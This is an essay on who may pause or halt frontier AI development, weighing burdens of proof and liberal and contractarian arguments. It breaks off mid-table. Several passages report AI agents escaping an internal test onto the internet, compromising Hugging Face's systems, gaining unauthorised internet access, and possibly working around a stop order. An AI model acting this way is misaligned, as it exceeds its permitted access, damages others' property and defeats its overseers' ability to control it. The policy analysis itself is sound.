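# The presumption against interfering with AI developers, and who may order a pause or halt

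## What a presumption against interference is, and what can be halted

A presumption against interference is a default under which AI developers may proceed unless whoever wants to stop them makes a sufficient case. It matters most for frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The dispute over the presumption is about whether a developer should go ahead with a large training run when some researchers think the resulting model could do serious harm, others think the worry is overblown, and the tests so far don't clearly support either side.

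Waiting for more evidence about a training run favours one side or the other, depending on whether the run may start in the meantime. Somebody therefore needs a rule for deciding when the evidence is inconclusive, and a presumption is such a rule. Macagno and Walton, two theorists of argument, describe legal presumptions as practical devices for cases where the evidence can't prove a claim to the appropriate standard.

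### The four parts of a presumption

Modern accounts of presumption usually begin with Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop who wrote a textbook of rhetoric. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, quote his warning that a presumption in favour of a claim means that the claim stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it, not that the claim is probable. A court that presumes a defendant innocent takes no view on how many defendants are innocent. Likewise, someone can hold that developers may proceed by default and still think a particular run dangerous.

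A presumption about AI developers has four parts, and people who argue about it often fix one or two of them and leave the rest vague. The default outcome is whether a training run goes ahead if nobody makes a case. The burden of proof is the duty to make the case, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the case must be. The fourth part is which considerations can defeat the presumption. These might include a model's measured ability to help build weapons or an earlier accident, or they might be limited to harm that has already happened. If only past harm counts, nobody can stop a training run in advance, however low the standard of proof, because a run that hasn't started has caused no harm.

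The choice of default can decide whether a run goes ahead, even when nobody disagrees about the evidence. Suppose an official has read all the evidence and sees a 40% chance that the run is unsafe, meaning that its risks exceed what society should accept, and suppose the standard of proof is 75%. Under a presumption against interference, the run goes ahead, because critics must show with 75% confidence that it is unsafe and they have only 40%. Under the opposite default, the run doesn't go ahead, because the developer must show with 75% confidence that it is safe and has only 60%.

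Now lower the standard to a bare balance of probabilities, 50%. The critics still fail with their 40%, but the developer succeeds with its 60%, and the run goes ahead under either default. In general, if $p$ is the probability that the run is unsafe and $s$ is the standard of proof, the two defaults give different results when $p$ lies between $1-s$ and $s$. At a 50% standard that range has no width, and the default only breaks exact ties. At 75% it covers half of all possible values of $p$, and at 95% it covers nine-tenths. A quarrel over who bears the burden is therefore close to empty until both sides have named a standard. (The calculation assumes the same standard on both sides. It also assumes an official who can put a number on the danger, and for a model more capable than any before it that number may be little better than a guess.)

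Lawyers further distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading whoever decides (Prakken and Sartor, 2006, *Presumptions and Burdens of Proof*). "Burden of proof" as used above means the burden of persuasion. The distinction is useful because the two burdens can fall on different parties. For example, a developer could have a duty to hand over its test results while its critics still have to show that those results justify a halt.

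Godden and Walton tie the strength of a presumption to the reason for having it, and add that defeating it should normally take less than conclusive proof of the opposite. Whately's account is less helpful here than it looks, because it supports both sides. He recognised a presumption against every change, which puts the burden of proof on reformers. But he also gave reformers the reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must prove that it is needed. A powerful new AI model is a change to the world, and an order against training it is a restriction. Anyone who finds it obvious where the burden lies has probably overlooked one of these presumptions.

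Alfred Sidgwick, a later critic whom Godden and Walton also discuss, argued that rules about the burden of proof bind people only where some institution has the authority to set them. Elsewhere, telling an opponent to prove something amounts to asking a favour. Much of the public argument about AI is like this. Critics can insist that the developer must prove safety first, but if no institution with power over the developer agrees, the developer can start the training run anyway.

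### The two poles, and the ground between them

Permissionless innovation is at one end of the range of positions. Adam Thierer, an American policy writer with a book of that title, explains it in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) as the idea that people may generally experiment with new technologies and business models without asking first. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes it in terms of burdens, with innovation going ahead "unless and until it demonstrably causes harm".

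The precautionary principle takes the opposite position. Its classic wording, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, calls for measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Taken alone, that wording only removes incomplete proof as an excuse for inaction. Thierer attacks a much stricter rule, which holds an innovation back until its creators prove it will cause no theoretical harm, a test hardly anything could pass. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, gives a better version to compare with a presumption against interference. In that version, the principle shifts the burden of proof to the people promoting the technology, without specifying the standard of proof.

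The law mostly permits new inventions by default. Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, treat free diffusion as the rule and sectors like medicines and commercial aircraft as exceptions. For each exception, legislators had to define the sector, forbid sales without prior authorisation, set criteria and require tests. The aim is to avoid approving a harmful product, and the usual complaint is that this raises costs and stifles innovation. For AI, the corresponding mistakes are a missed halt, where nobody stops work that should have been stopped, and a wrongful halt, where someone stops work that was safe enough to continue. A default that makes one mistake rarer tends to make the other more common. The US state committees covered in *Regulating AI* seem to have taken the permissive default for granted, since their reports hardly considered slowing or refusing the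 adoption of AI.

Thierer accepts precaution as an exception where harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and he puts autonomous weapons in that class. He doesn't make clear how many of these features a harm must have. The frontier training run in the opening case might threaten a catastrophic and irreversible harm that is neither probable nor immediate, so his test forbids the run if any one feature is enough but permits it if all are required. Writing in May 2022, before ChatGPT, he thought the vast majority of AI technologies fell well outside the exception.

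Most middle positions apply different rules to different AI systems or developers. Eguiluz and Laukyte (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, defend the European Union's AI Act as a risk-based scheme that acts early enough to prevent harm and is flexible enough for innovation to continue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours duties in proportion to risk, with thresholds to determine who owes them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have set the threshold at $100 million in training costs. Thresholds allow a permissive default for most developers and a stricter one for a few, but they are difficult to choose because danger is harder to measure than training cost.

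### Where a halt can fall

Anyone who wants to halt AI development has to stop a specific activity, and a frontier model goes through several before it reaches the public. These activities overlap in practice, and developers often return to an earlier one.

| Stage | What happens | What a halt here stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns from a vast dataset. This sets its weights, the internal numbers that hold what it has learned, and gives it its basic abilities. | The next, larger model | All existing models, further training of those models, smaller experiments |
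| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts tasks such as programming, a scorer grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. | Gains in skill and independence from this kind of training | The pretrained model and earlier versions already in service |
| Internal use | Staff put the model to work inside the company, including on AI research. | Its help in building a successor, and accidents during that work | Older models, research by humans, and often training |
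| Release | The developer gives customers or the public access. | New access from outside | Internal use and further training |
| Operation | The released model answers requests and acts for its users. | The developer's own service | Copies of the weights held elsewhere, and actions already under way |

Pretraining is the most expensive and time-consuming of these stages, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains, which makes it an obvious place to intervene. But a halt there would not affect existing models. Some researchers see this as an advantage. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley describe a plan to stop frontier training for perhaps ten years by replacing today's AI chips with chips that can run existing models but can't practically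 train new ones. People could keep using their chatbots, though any dangers those chatbots already pose would remain.

A ban on release has the opposite gap, because it doesn't prevent harm from systems that a company is still testing internally. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, found a way onto the open internet during an internal OpenAI test. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode, which the legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026), shows that approval before public release can't be the only safeguard.

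Perez also argues that agents make halts harder at the operating stage, because an agent's activity runs across models, cloud services, tools and users, and stopping it at one point may leave it running at another. A capable agent may also work around the stop. Once outsiders have downloaded a model's published weights, the developer can shut down its own service but can't switch off their copies.

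### Halt, pause, pacing, delayed release, recall

A halt is any decision or order that stops training, internal use, release or operation, for any length of time. A pause is a halt that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause when it asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The ten-year chip plan is also a pause. If a pause ends on a condition, someone has to judge whether the developer has met it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes a recent delay at Anthropic on this point, because Anthropic alone decides when its own safety work is good enough.

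A delayed release keeps a finished model from the public for a while, though the developer may keep using it internally. A recall withdraws a model that people already use, much as regulators withdraw a drug after reports of side effects. Recalls matter even when models need strict approval before release, because tests under controlled conditions miss some problems. They are more disruptive than delays, since customers may already depend on the model.

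Pacing limits how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, instead calls for capabilities to grow slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. A fixed timetable could meet the first definition but not Amodei's standard if safety research still fell behind.

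Writers use the word "pause" in different ways, which causes confusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", yet he also announces a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next pretraining run. A LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls that delay a pause. Both usages make sense, because one company paused one stage of its work as part of a policy of pacing. UA.News reports that the company's smaller-scale research continued throughout. Short halts can also be a regular part of pacing. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successor.

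### Who might intervene

The developer's own leaders and staff usually know about a run before anyone else. A board or chief executive can order a halt that employees must obey. Employees can object, refuse or resign. In July 2026, 1,293 people at frontier companies signed a public statement in favour of pacing, though most of them could only ask for it. Rival companies have no authority over one another, but they can match each other's restraint or agree on it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI wants common industry standards so that companies that spend longer on testing don't lose out to faster ones.

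The powers to halt AI development differ by branch of government. Regulators generally need a legislature to grant their powers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal for a US law under which authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses unacceptable risks. The executive can sometimes act faster by using powers that legislators wrote for other purposes, as in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Courts can issue injunctions, but only after someone sues. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* links to coverage of one such suit, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which seeks to stop AI development. Legislatures can forbid an activity or create the powers that regulators lack. Other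 countries can't command a developer on foreign soil, but they can close their markets to its models, withhold equipment it needs, or bargain for joint restraint.

Authority to halt something is the recognised right to order a halt that others must obey, which is different from being able to stop it. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion on its own systems without knowing where it came from, but it had no authority over the test that produced it. Perez had two language models sort some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, so his percentages are rough, but he found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Among the cases where a stop was possible but absent, those involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores usually had someone with the practical means to stop the system but nobody with clear legal authority. With vehicles, robots and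 other autonomous systems, the technical means were mostly missing, which calls for a different remedy.

In 2023, pausing or halting AI development was mainly a subject for open letters. During 2026, the US government's directive took two leading models out of service, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. OpenAI later said that it had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after another one gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic also postponed a pretraining run planned for November. It said that it wanted better security and better alignment, meaning a model that behaves more reliably as its developers intend, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The run is now due to start in January 2027, and the company says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.

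## Liberal arguments for leaving developers alone

Anthropic needed nobody's permission to plan a training run for November 2026, or to move it to January. The best-known defence of that freedom comes from liberal political philosophy, which holds that people may act as they choose until someone justifies stopping them. Classic liberal writers had individuals in mind, and they gave the firmest protection to conduct that endangers only the person who chooses it. The argument needs extending before it covers frontier AI developers, because they are companies and a dangerous model could hurt people who had no say in building it.

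### The case for leaving individuals alone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) begins with John Locke, who thought people naturally free to act as they see fit "without asking leave". It then quotes John Stuart Mill, for whom "the burden of proof is supposed to be with those who are against liberty". That line comes from *The Subjection of Women*. Ten years earlier Mill, in *On Liberty*, had given his reasons, which run roughly as follows:

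1. An adult cares more about their own wellbeing than almost anyone else does, and knows far more about their own circumstances.
2. When society overrules adults about their own affairs, it relies on general assumptions that may be wrong or may not fit the case.
3. Society should therefore leave adults free in what concerns only themselves, and use force against them only to prevent harm to others.

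Mill's principle bans interference in a person's own affairs outright, rather than setting a presumption against it. It protects other conduct less than people tend to remember. Once conduct damages other people's interests, Mill writes, "society has jurisdiction over it", and whether interfering would promote the general welfare becomes open to discussion, though society may still decide not to interfere.

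Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, came closer to a true presumption. In a passage that Mises Wire quotes, he and Hyman Gross start from the premises that most of us think our own liberty precious and that consistency inclines us to value other people's liberty equally. They conclude that, other things being equal, the law should leave people to make their own choices, and that any legal restriction needs a special justification. But other things are often unequal, and Feinberg's *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* treats it as nearly beyond dispute that preventing harm to others, or an unreasonable risk of harm, is a reason for prohibiting something.

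Stanley Benn illustrated the presumption with a man splitting pebbles on a beach. A passer-by may wonder why he does it, but he doesn't owe her a justification, though she would owe him one if she stopped him. Benn placed the burden of justification on whoever interferes because people have projects of their own and need no reason to pursue them harmlessly.

Gerald Gaus generalised this into a "Fundamental Liberal Principle", which an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. It holds that freedom is morally basic and needs no justification. Coercion limits freedom, so anyone who coerces must justify doing so, and governments coerce all the time. Not everyone reasons this way instinctively. *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) reports experiments on when people learning a set of moral rules assume that anything not forbidden is allowed, which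 suggests that the assumption depends on circumstances.

Randy Barnett, an American constitutional scholar, argues that judges should apply the presumption by treating a restriction on liberty as invalid until the government shows that it is necessary and proper. His premises are that people hold rights before any government exists and that legislators are poor judges of their own powers. His presumption covers only conduct that doesn't violate the rights of others.

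A contributor to a Liberty Fund (2018) debate doubts that liberty was ever the default. He finds no support for the idea in David Hume, and he notes that American authorities routinely confiscate property and leave the owner to prove that no tax was due. The presumption of innocence appears in the law of countries as different as Japan and Iran, so it is a poor guide to which societies put liberty first. Liberals can fairly reply that the presumption of liberty describes how governments ought to behave, but then they have to argue for it and can't simply point to custom.

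### What officials cannot know

These arguments would protect people even from an official who knew everything, whereas the economist Friedrich Hayek argued from how little officials know. He held that good decisions depend on facts about particular times and places, which are scattered among millions of people. Much of this knowledge is unspoken, and people often discover it only when they have to choose. He concluded that no central authority can collect it, so the law should set general rules and let people experiment.

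*Law Proofing the Future*, by the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson, applies this argument to AI. Several American states have passed laws against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. These laws may protect some voters from deception but may also deter political parody, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Legislators who act anyway write a guess into law and punish people who depart from it. Dickinson points out that scientists still disagree about moderate drinking after a century of interest, and he sees little hope of wise laws on generative AI today.

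Anthony de Jasay makes a purely logical argument about ignorance to show that critics of an act should bear the burden of proof. As *Liberty, Presumption of* sets it out, a critic can establish a particular reason for thinking the act harmful, but someone who wants to act can't refute every possible reason, because critics can always think of another. FEE describes how de Jasay uses this against the precautionary principle. The argument works against a demand that a developer prove its model will never cause any harm, but not against a fixed list of safety tests, which a developer can finish, much as drug companies already do.

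Adam Thierer's case for permissionless innovation depends mostly on the value of learning by trial and error. In his Technology Liberation Front essay, he argues that designers find faults this way, so precautionary rules can miss harms that nobody foresaw while forbidding things that would have turned out fine. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), he adds a historical comparison. In the 1950s, American broadcasting regulators prevented DuMont from becoming a national television network, and viewers waited another thirty years for Fox. Computer companies needed no licence to launch a product, and they flourished. This comparison is good evidence against licences that shield established firms from competition, but weaker evidence against safety rules, because nobody considered DuMont a safety risk.

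An earlier article in Communications of the ACM cites a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, in which a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars leads to 15,500 additional deaths and a 25% delay to 112,400. The figures depend on the cars being much safer than human drivers. Even so, they show why ordering a halt wrongly can be as serious as failing to order one that is needed, although the victims are harder to identify.

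Trial and error works well when knowledge is scattered and mistakes are correctable. Knowledge about how hospitals, farms and schools might use a model is scattered in the way Hayek described. But a small number of people at a handful of companies hold most of the knowledge about what a model can do during training, and officials could get much of it by asking for test results or placing an evaluator inside the developer. Even the developer doesn't know some of the important facts. Thierer approvingly quotes the writer Virginia Postrel, who calls mistakes "the correctable by-products of experimentation", but that description doesn't fit a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.

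Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, suspect that support for Thierer's approach rests on an unstated doubt that AI will become very powerful. They grant that complaints about the overregulation of nuclear power have held up well, but hardly anyone would let private buyers acquire nuclear weapons. Thierer already makes an exception for catastrophic technologies, so this point doesn't refute him. The dispute is therefore largely about whether frontier models fall under that exception, and whether a government could find out in time.

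Winter and Bullock think governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. Governments that start only when the danger is obvious will probably act too late or too harshly. Winter and Bullock also reject strict precaution, partly because it ignores the harm regulation can do and partly because advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They would leave developers mostly free for now while governments learn how to regulate them. This keeps the presumption against interference but treats officials' ignorance as something a government can partly fix.

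### From a person to a company

Thierer objects that precaution treats AI innovations as guilty until proven innocent, "a legal standard generally shunned as unfair to individuals". He doesn't defend extending this objection from individuals to AI companies. The presumption of innocence protects people from prison and disgrace for things they may not have done, but a company that has to wait three months before a training run faces neither.

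Feinberg speaks of a general presumption against coercion in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, but his main theory concerns criminal law. Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg focused on criminal law because he thought the condemnation and penalties that follow a conviction differ in kind from something like a tax. Arneson rightly notes that a court order backed by a penalty also coerces people, so an order to halt a training run would coerce a developer. By Feinberg's reasoning, though, that order would need less justification than a criminal conviction.

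Benn's example is also hard to apply to AI companies, because the man on the beach has a project of his own, whereas a company's projects belong to the people who own, run and work for it. Liberals can answer that these people have liberties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for classical liberals, nobody is really free without the freedom to start a business with whatever capital they can raise. Hayek adds the political argument that a free press is impossible where the government controls the printing equipment. A government that chose which AI models could exist would have comparable power over what people read and write, which is a reason to protect users as well as companies.

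Both replies succeed, but they make the company's claim only as strong as the claims of the people behind it. An engineer who can't start one enormous training run can still publish research, build smaller models or change jobs. Investors may lose money while they wait. These losses are real, but much smaller than the loss of a basic personal liberty.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most classical liberal economists of the nineteenth century supported health, safety and fire regulations, as well as licences for professionals. Mill defended free trade on different grounds from personal liberty, because selling things to the public affects other people. Anyone who wants to exempt AI companies from safety rules altogether therefore has to rely on more recent thinkers than the classical liberals.

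### Risk to people who did not choose it

In the chapter of *On Liberty* titled *Of Individuality, as one of the Elements of Well-being*, Mill says that people may act on their opinions "so long as it is at their own risk and peril". He calls this condition indispensable. A frontier developer can't meet it if its model might injure outsiders. Limited liability widens the problem, because shareholders can lose their investment but usually nothing more, and any damage beyond the company's assets falls on someone else. (Contractarians ask whether outsiders might nonetheless have reason to accept such risks.)

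Mill allows interference before an injury occurs. Where there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public, he moves the case out of "the province of liberty" and into morality or law. For example, he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, though he wouldn't punish anyone simply for being drunk.

Much then depends on the word "definite", which Mill leaves undefined in that passage. If testers find that a model can attack a power grid and that its safeguards don't work, the risk is definite on any sensible reading. The risk is harder to classify when tests can't settle how dangerous a training run is. Defenders of the run might compare its risk to what Mill calls "merely contingent" injury, which he wants society to tolerate. But he was discussing people who neglect themselves and so become less useful to others, an inconvenience that he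 thought "society can afford to bear", and society may not be able to bear a catastrophe. Mill had no clear category for a possibly enormous risk to others that nobody can measure, which is the kind of risk that worries critics of frontier training.

Mill's original reasons for trusting individuals apply only partly to AI developers. A developer usually knows more about its model than outsiders do, but it doesn't have the most at stake in everyone else's safety. Mill writes that in personal matters "the decision ought to rest with those who are to abide the consequences". If a training run could hurt millions of people, the same principle is a reason to give the public a say in it.

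### Pettit and unchecked power

Philip Pettit defends a different idea of freedom, which he traces to the Roman republic. He thinks people are unfree whenever someone has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it. The usual example is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone but could interfere at any time. On the more familiar view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Isaiah Berlin, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them.

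Berlin holds that every enforced law takes away some freedom, although the loss may be worthwhile. Pettit holds that a law doesn't dominate people if it follows fair rules and they can hold the lawmakers to account, so his view supports a presumption against unchecked power rather than against interference.

Pettit's theory counts against developers as they operate now. If a company alone decides whether to run a model that could hurt outsiders, their safety depends on its goodwill. A voluntary pause doesn't change this, because the company can end it whenever it likes. But Pettit is concerned with power to interfere in people's choices, and a company that might cause an accident isn't obviously interfering with anyone. His theory fits better where a developer could cut off a service that hospitals depend on, or could direct highly capable systems against its opponents.

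Pettit's ideal of government counts just as much against an executive who can stop any model for any reason, because under it nobody, "including the government", has arbitrary power over a citizen. Developers who feared such an official would have reason to please him even if he never issued an order. Thierer describes how American broadcasting regulators used hints and threats to get this kind of compliance, a practice known as "regulation by raised eyebrow".

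Companies and officials could both reduce the problem by acting on published grounds, giving reasons and submitting to independent review. Some philosophers, Gaus among them, doubt that anyone can say precisely when one person could interfere arbitrarily with another. This seems easier to judge for a formal power to halt AI development, because a lawyer can see from the statute who may overrule the official.

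### Lawsuits, narrow rules and distrust of officials

Liberals who accept that AI can harm outsiders often prefer to deal with the harm afterwards. Thierer's Technology Liberation Front essay lists civil lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law among the remedies that already exist. If developers must pay for the damage they cause, they have a reason to prevent it, and officials don't have to predict it. This approach works well for faulty software or bad medical advice, less well when victims can't trace the cause of their injury, and very badly when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. If a developer worth $100 billion caused a $1 trillion disaster, lawsuits could recover at most a tenth of the loss, so the developer has too little reason to guard against the rest.

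Liberals also often propose narrow rules, but they mean different things by "narrow". The article in Communications of the ACM recommends targeted legal measures for truly hard problems, while Dickinson wants changes in the law to be rare, modest and general. A statute that applied only to frontier developers would be targeted, but it would also be specific to one technology, which Dickinson warns against. For catastrophic risks, a targeted statute looks better, because general law acts mostly after the harm and because a statute for a few companies leaves everyone else alone. Its weakness is that rules tend to outlast their purpose, which an expiry date would help prevent. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never changed since their adoption.

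Distrust of officials would be reasonable even if everyone agreed that frontier AI was dangerous. Dickinson argues that well-organised industries tend to shape the rules that govern them, and that governments enforce rules selectively. An official with the power to halt a model could use that power against a critic or to help a friend's company. But this is a stronger argument for limiting the power than for withholding it, because a company rich enough to capture a regulator would still be influential without one.

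### How far the presumption reaches

The presumption against interference is strong for most of what AI developers do, including small experiments, published research and products whose failures are limited enough for courts to remedy. Mill gave opinions more protection than actions, so research papers and public arguments have an especially good claim to protection. In all these cases, mistakes can be corrected and knowledge is spread among many people, so critics should have to show a real harm before anyone intervenes.

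The liberal case for leaving developers alone is weaker for the largest pretraining runs, for the internal use of a new model to build its successor, and for the first release of a model more capable than any before it. The developer's freedom still counts here, and officials should have to give reasons for a halt. But the risk falls partly on outsiders, so the liberal arguments don't justify a standard of proof as high as 75%, under which a run with a 70% chance of being unsafe would go ahead. They support a standard closer to 50%, at least for a short pause, which restricts the developer less than a permanent ban.

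The presumption does not protect some kinds of conduct at all. OpenAI's agents were already damaging someone else's property when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, so the case for stopping them didn't depend on a theory of risk. The presumption also doesn't protect publishing the weights of a model that tests have shown would help its users commit mass murder, because the developer couldn't take the copies back. In both cases, officials would still have to choose a measure that does more good than harm and meet Pettit's demand for rules and independent review.

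## Contractarian arguments about restraint, risk and consent

Mill's reasoning gives the public a say in a training run that could hurt millions of people, but it doesn't settle what they should agree to. Contractarians try to work this out from the principle that a rule is justified if the people it binds would agree to it. A rule of non-interference binds everyone who would have to let a training run go ahead, including people the run might kill, so it is justified only if they would accept it too.

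Contractarians give different reasons why people would agree to shared rules. In the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, people agree because each expects to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* places the economist James Buchanan and the philosopher David Gauthier in this tradition. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon instead looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, assuming that people want to be able to justify themselves to one another. His version is usually called "contractualism". The difference matters for AI because a powerful company can hold out for better terms in a bargain, but its power gives it no advantage under Scanlon's test.

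### The starting point of the bargain

The terms people would accept depend on what happens if they don't agree. Hobbes thought life without government so dangerous that people would hand their powers of judgment and self-defence to a sovereign. If an AI race were equally dangerous, his argument would support a ruler with almost unlimited power to halt it, which is far more than most critics of AI developers want.

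Buchanan starts the bargain from whatever people would get if they didn't cooperate. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, rejects this starting point because it lets people profit from having taken advantage of others. Suppose a training run would earn a developer $10 billion, and the risk is as bad for the public as losing $30 billion. If the bargain starts with the developer free to proceed, the public has reason to pay the developer between $10 billion and $30 billion to stop. If the developer needs the public's agreement first, it has to offer at least $30 billion, so it drops the run without any payment being made.

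The run stops either way, but under Buchanan's starting point the developer makes at least $10 billion from not endangering people. Other companies would then have a reason to plan dangerous runs just to be paid for abandoning them.

### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier's alternative, the "proviso", rules out bettering oneself by worsening the situation of others. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, quotes a version with an exception for someone who can't otherwise avoid worsening their own position. Gauthier also distinguishes worsening someone's situation from failing to improve it. Applied to an AI developer, the proviso compares how a person fares with how they would have fared if the developer hadn't been there. A company that keeps a useful medical model to itself therefore doesn't violate it.

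It is less clear whether a developer violates the proviso by imposing a catastrophic risk. Gauthier accepts that someone who dumps waste in a river may harm a neighbour downstream without violating the proviso, since the polluter would gain just as much if nobody lived there. A developer could argue the same about its model, because it profits from what the model can do and the danger is a by-product. But a developer that skips precautions saves money by leaving outsiders with a risk it could have reduced. That saving looks like a gain at their expense, especially since Gauthier meant the proviso to govern people who hope to trade and cooperate.

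Another difficulty is that a risky run may hurt nobody. Judged beforehand, it makes an outsider worse off only if the risk to that person outweighs their expected gains, perhaps from better medicine. Large benefits to customers don't offset the loss to an outsider who gains nothing.

The exception gives developers only limited help. Missing out on future profit doesn't make a company worse off than it already is. A company that stops alone might lose existing customers to a rival, so the exception could excuse it for continuing while its rivals do, but not for resisting a halt that applied to all of them. On the most plausible reading, then, a developer satisfies the proviso if it has taken reasonable precautions and the remaining risk is worth bearing for each person exposed to it, which few developers could show for a catastrophic risk.

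### Nozick on risky acts

The American libertarian Robert Nozick thought of rights as a boundary around each person. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks why society forbids people to cross that boundary at all, instead of letting them cross it and compensate their victims. Full compensation would leave a victim no worse off than if nothing had happened.

Nozick's main answer is fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger tells that same person, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000", he will probably spend the month frightened. Many people would feel this fear without ever being attacked, and nobody would compensate them. Nozick adds that some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and that the person responsible may not have the money.

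He doesn't want to forbid every crossing without consent, though, because it is sometimes impossible to know in advance who will be hurt, or too expensive to ask them. This leaves acts that only might hurt someone. Nozick concedes that believers in natural rights have no principled way to say how small a risk must be before it stops violating anyone's rights. He considers three ways to treat a risky act:

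1. Forbid it, even if it turns out to hurt nobody.
2. Permit it if the person responsible compensates anyone who is actually hurt.
3. Permit it if the person responsible compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

Compensating victims, like lawsuits, isn't credible when a disaster costs more than the developer is worth, and there might be few survivors to pay. Compensating everyone exposed to the risk would cost $80 billion, even at $10 for each of eight billion people. Prohibition is the only practical option of the three.

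Nozick also discusses the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death without paying for them. Each person would accept some danger from others in return for the freedom to pursue their own ends. The argument works well for driving but poorly for frontier training, because only a few companies impose that risk and the public can't impose a similar one in return.

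Nozick gives the example of someone with epilepsy who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. If society forbids him to drive, he has to pay for taxis so that other people can be safer. Nozick concludes that the people who gain this safety should compensate him for his disadvantage, and that society may have the right to stop him only on that condition. He offers this as a reply to critics who might object that society owes the man nothing if it has the right to stop him, and should leave him alone if it doesn't.

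He doesn't extend compensation to everyone whose activity is forbidden. In his view, people owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a factory owner they bar from using a profitable but dangerous process. Driving is a normal part of life, so a person who is forbidden to drive is at a disadvantage compared with others, while a manufacturer with other profitable options has merely lost its best one. People who do qualify receive compensation only for the disadvantage, which may be less than their full loss.

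A halted frontier developer is usually in the factory owner's position. If it can still sell its existing models, then under Nozick's principle it is owed no compensation for postponing a training run, however much profit it loses. A small company would have a stronger claim to compensation if the halt removed its only product, because Nozick thinks society should perhaps compensate people who lose their only way to earn a living. A company could also complain if it alone had to stop while rivals continued equally dangerous work, though halting the rivals too would be a better remedy than paying the company.

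Nozick admitted that he wasn't completely comfortable with a principle whose details he hadn't worked out. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's larger argument for a minimal state fails at every step. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls Nozick's treatment of risky but non-aggressive acts "radically mistaken". That criticism is more damaging here because a training run is such an act. Even if Nozick is right about compensation, he doesn't say how likely a disaster must be before someone may order a halt.

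### A one-in-10,000 disaster

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon considers an act wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. This test avoids the question of who could demand what in a bargain. He compares individuals' objections one at a time instead of adding them together, so a million people with mild headaches can't outweigh one person who would otherwise die.

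The verdict on a risky act can depend on whether people's objections are considered before the outcome is known (ex ante) or after (ex post). Suppose Bob dies in a traffic accident that was nobody's fault. Ex post, he would have been better off in a world without cars, and his death is worse than anyone else's inconvenience, which seems to forbid driving altogether. Ex ante, he faced a tiny risk in return for a lifetime of benefits, so he couldn't reasonably object. Scanlon favoured the ex post view in 1998, but he and most other contractualists have since moved to the ex ante view or a mixture of the two.

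A hypothetical country of ten million people is considering a training run and a medicine, each of which would bring the same benefits to each person. The training run has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing all of them. Everyone would take the medicine, which has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing each person independently.

| | Medicine | Training run |
|---|---|---|
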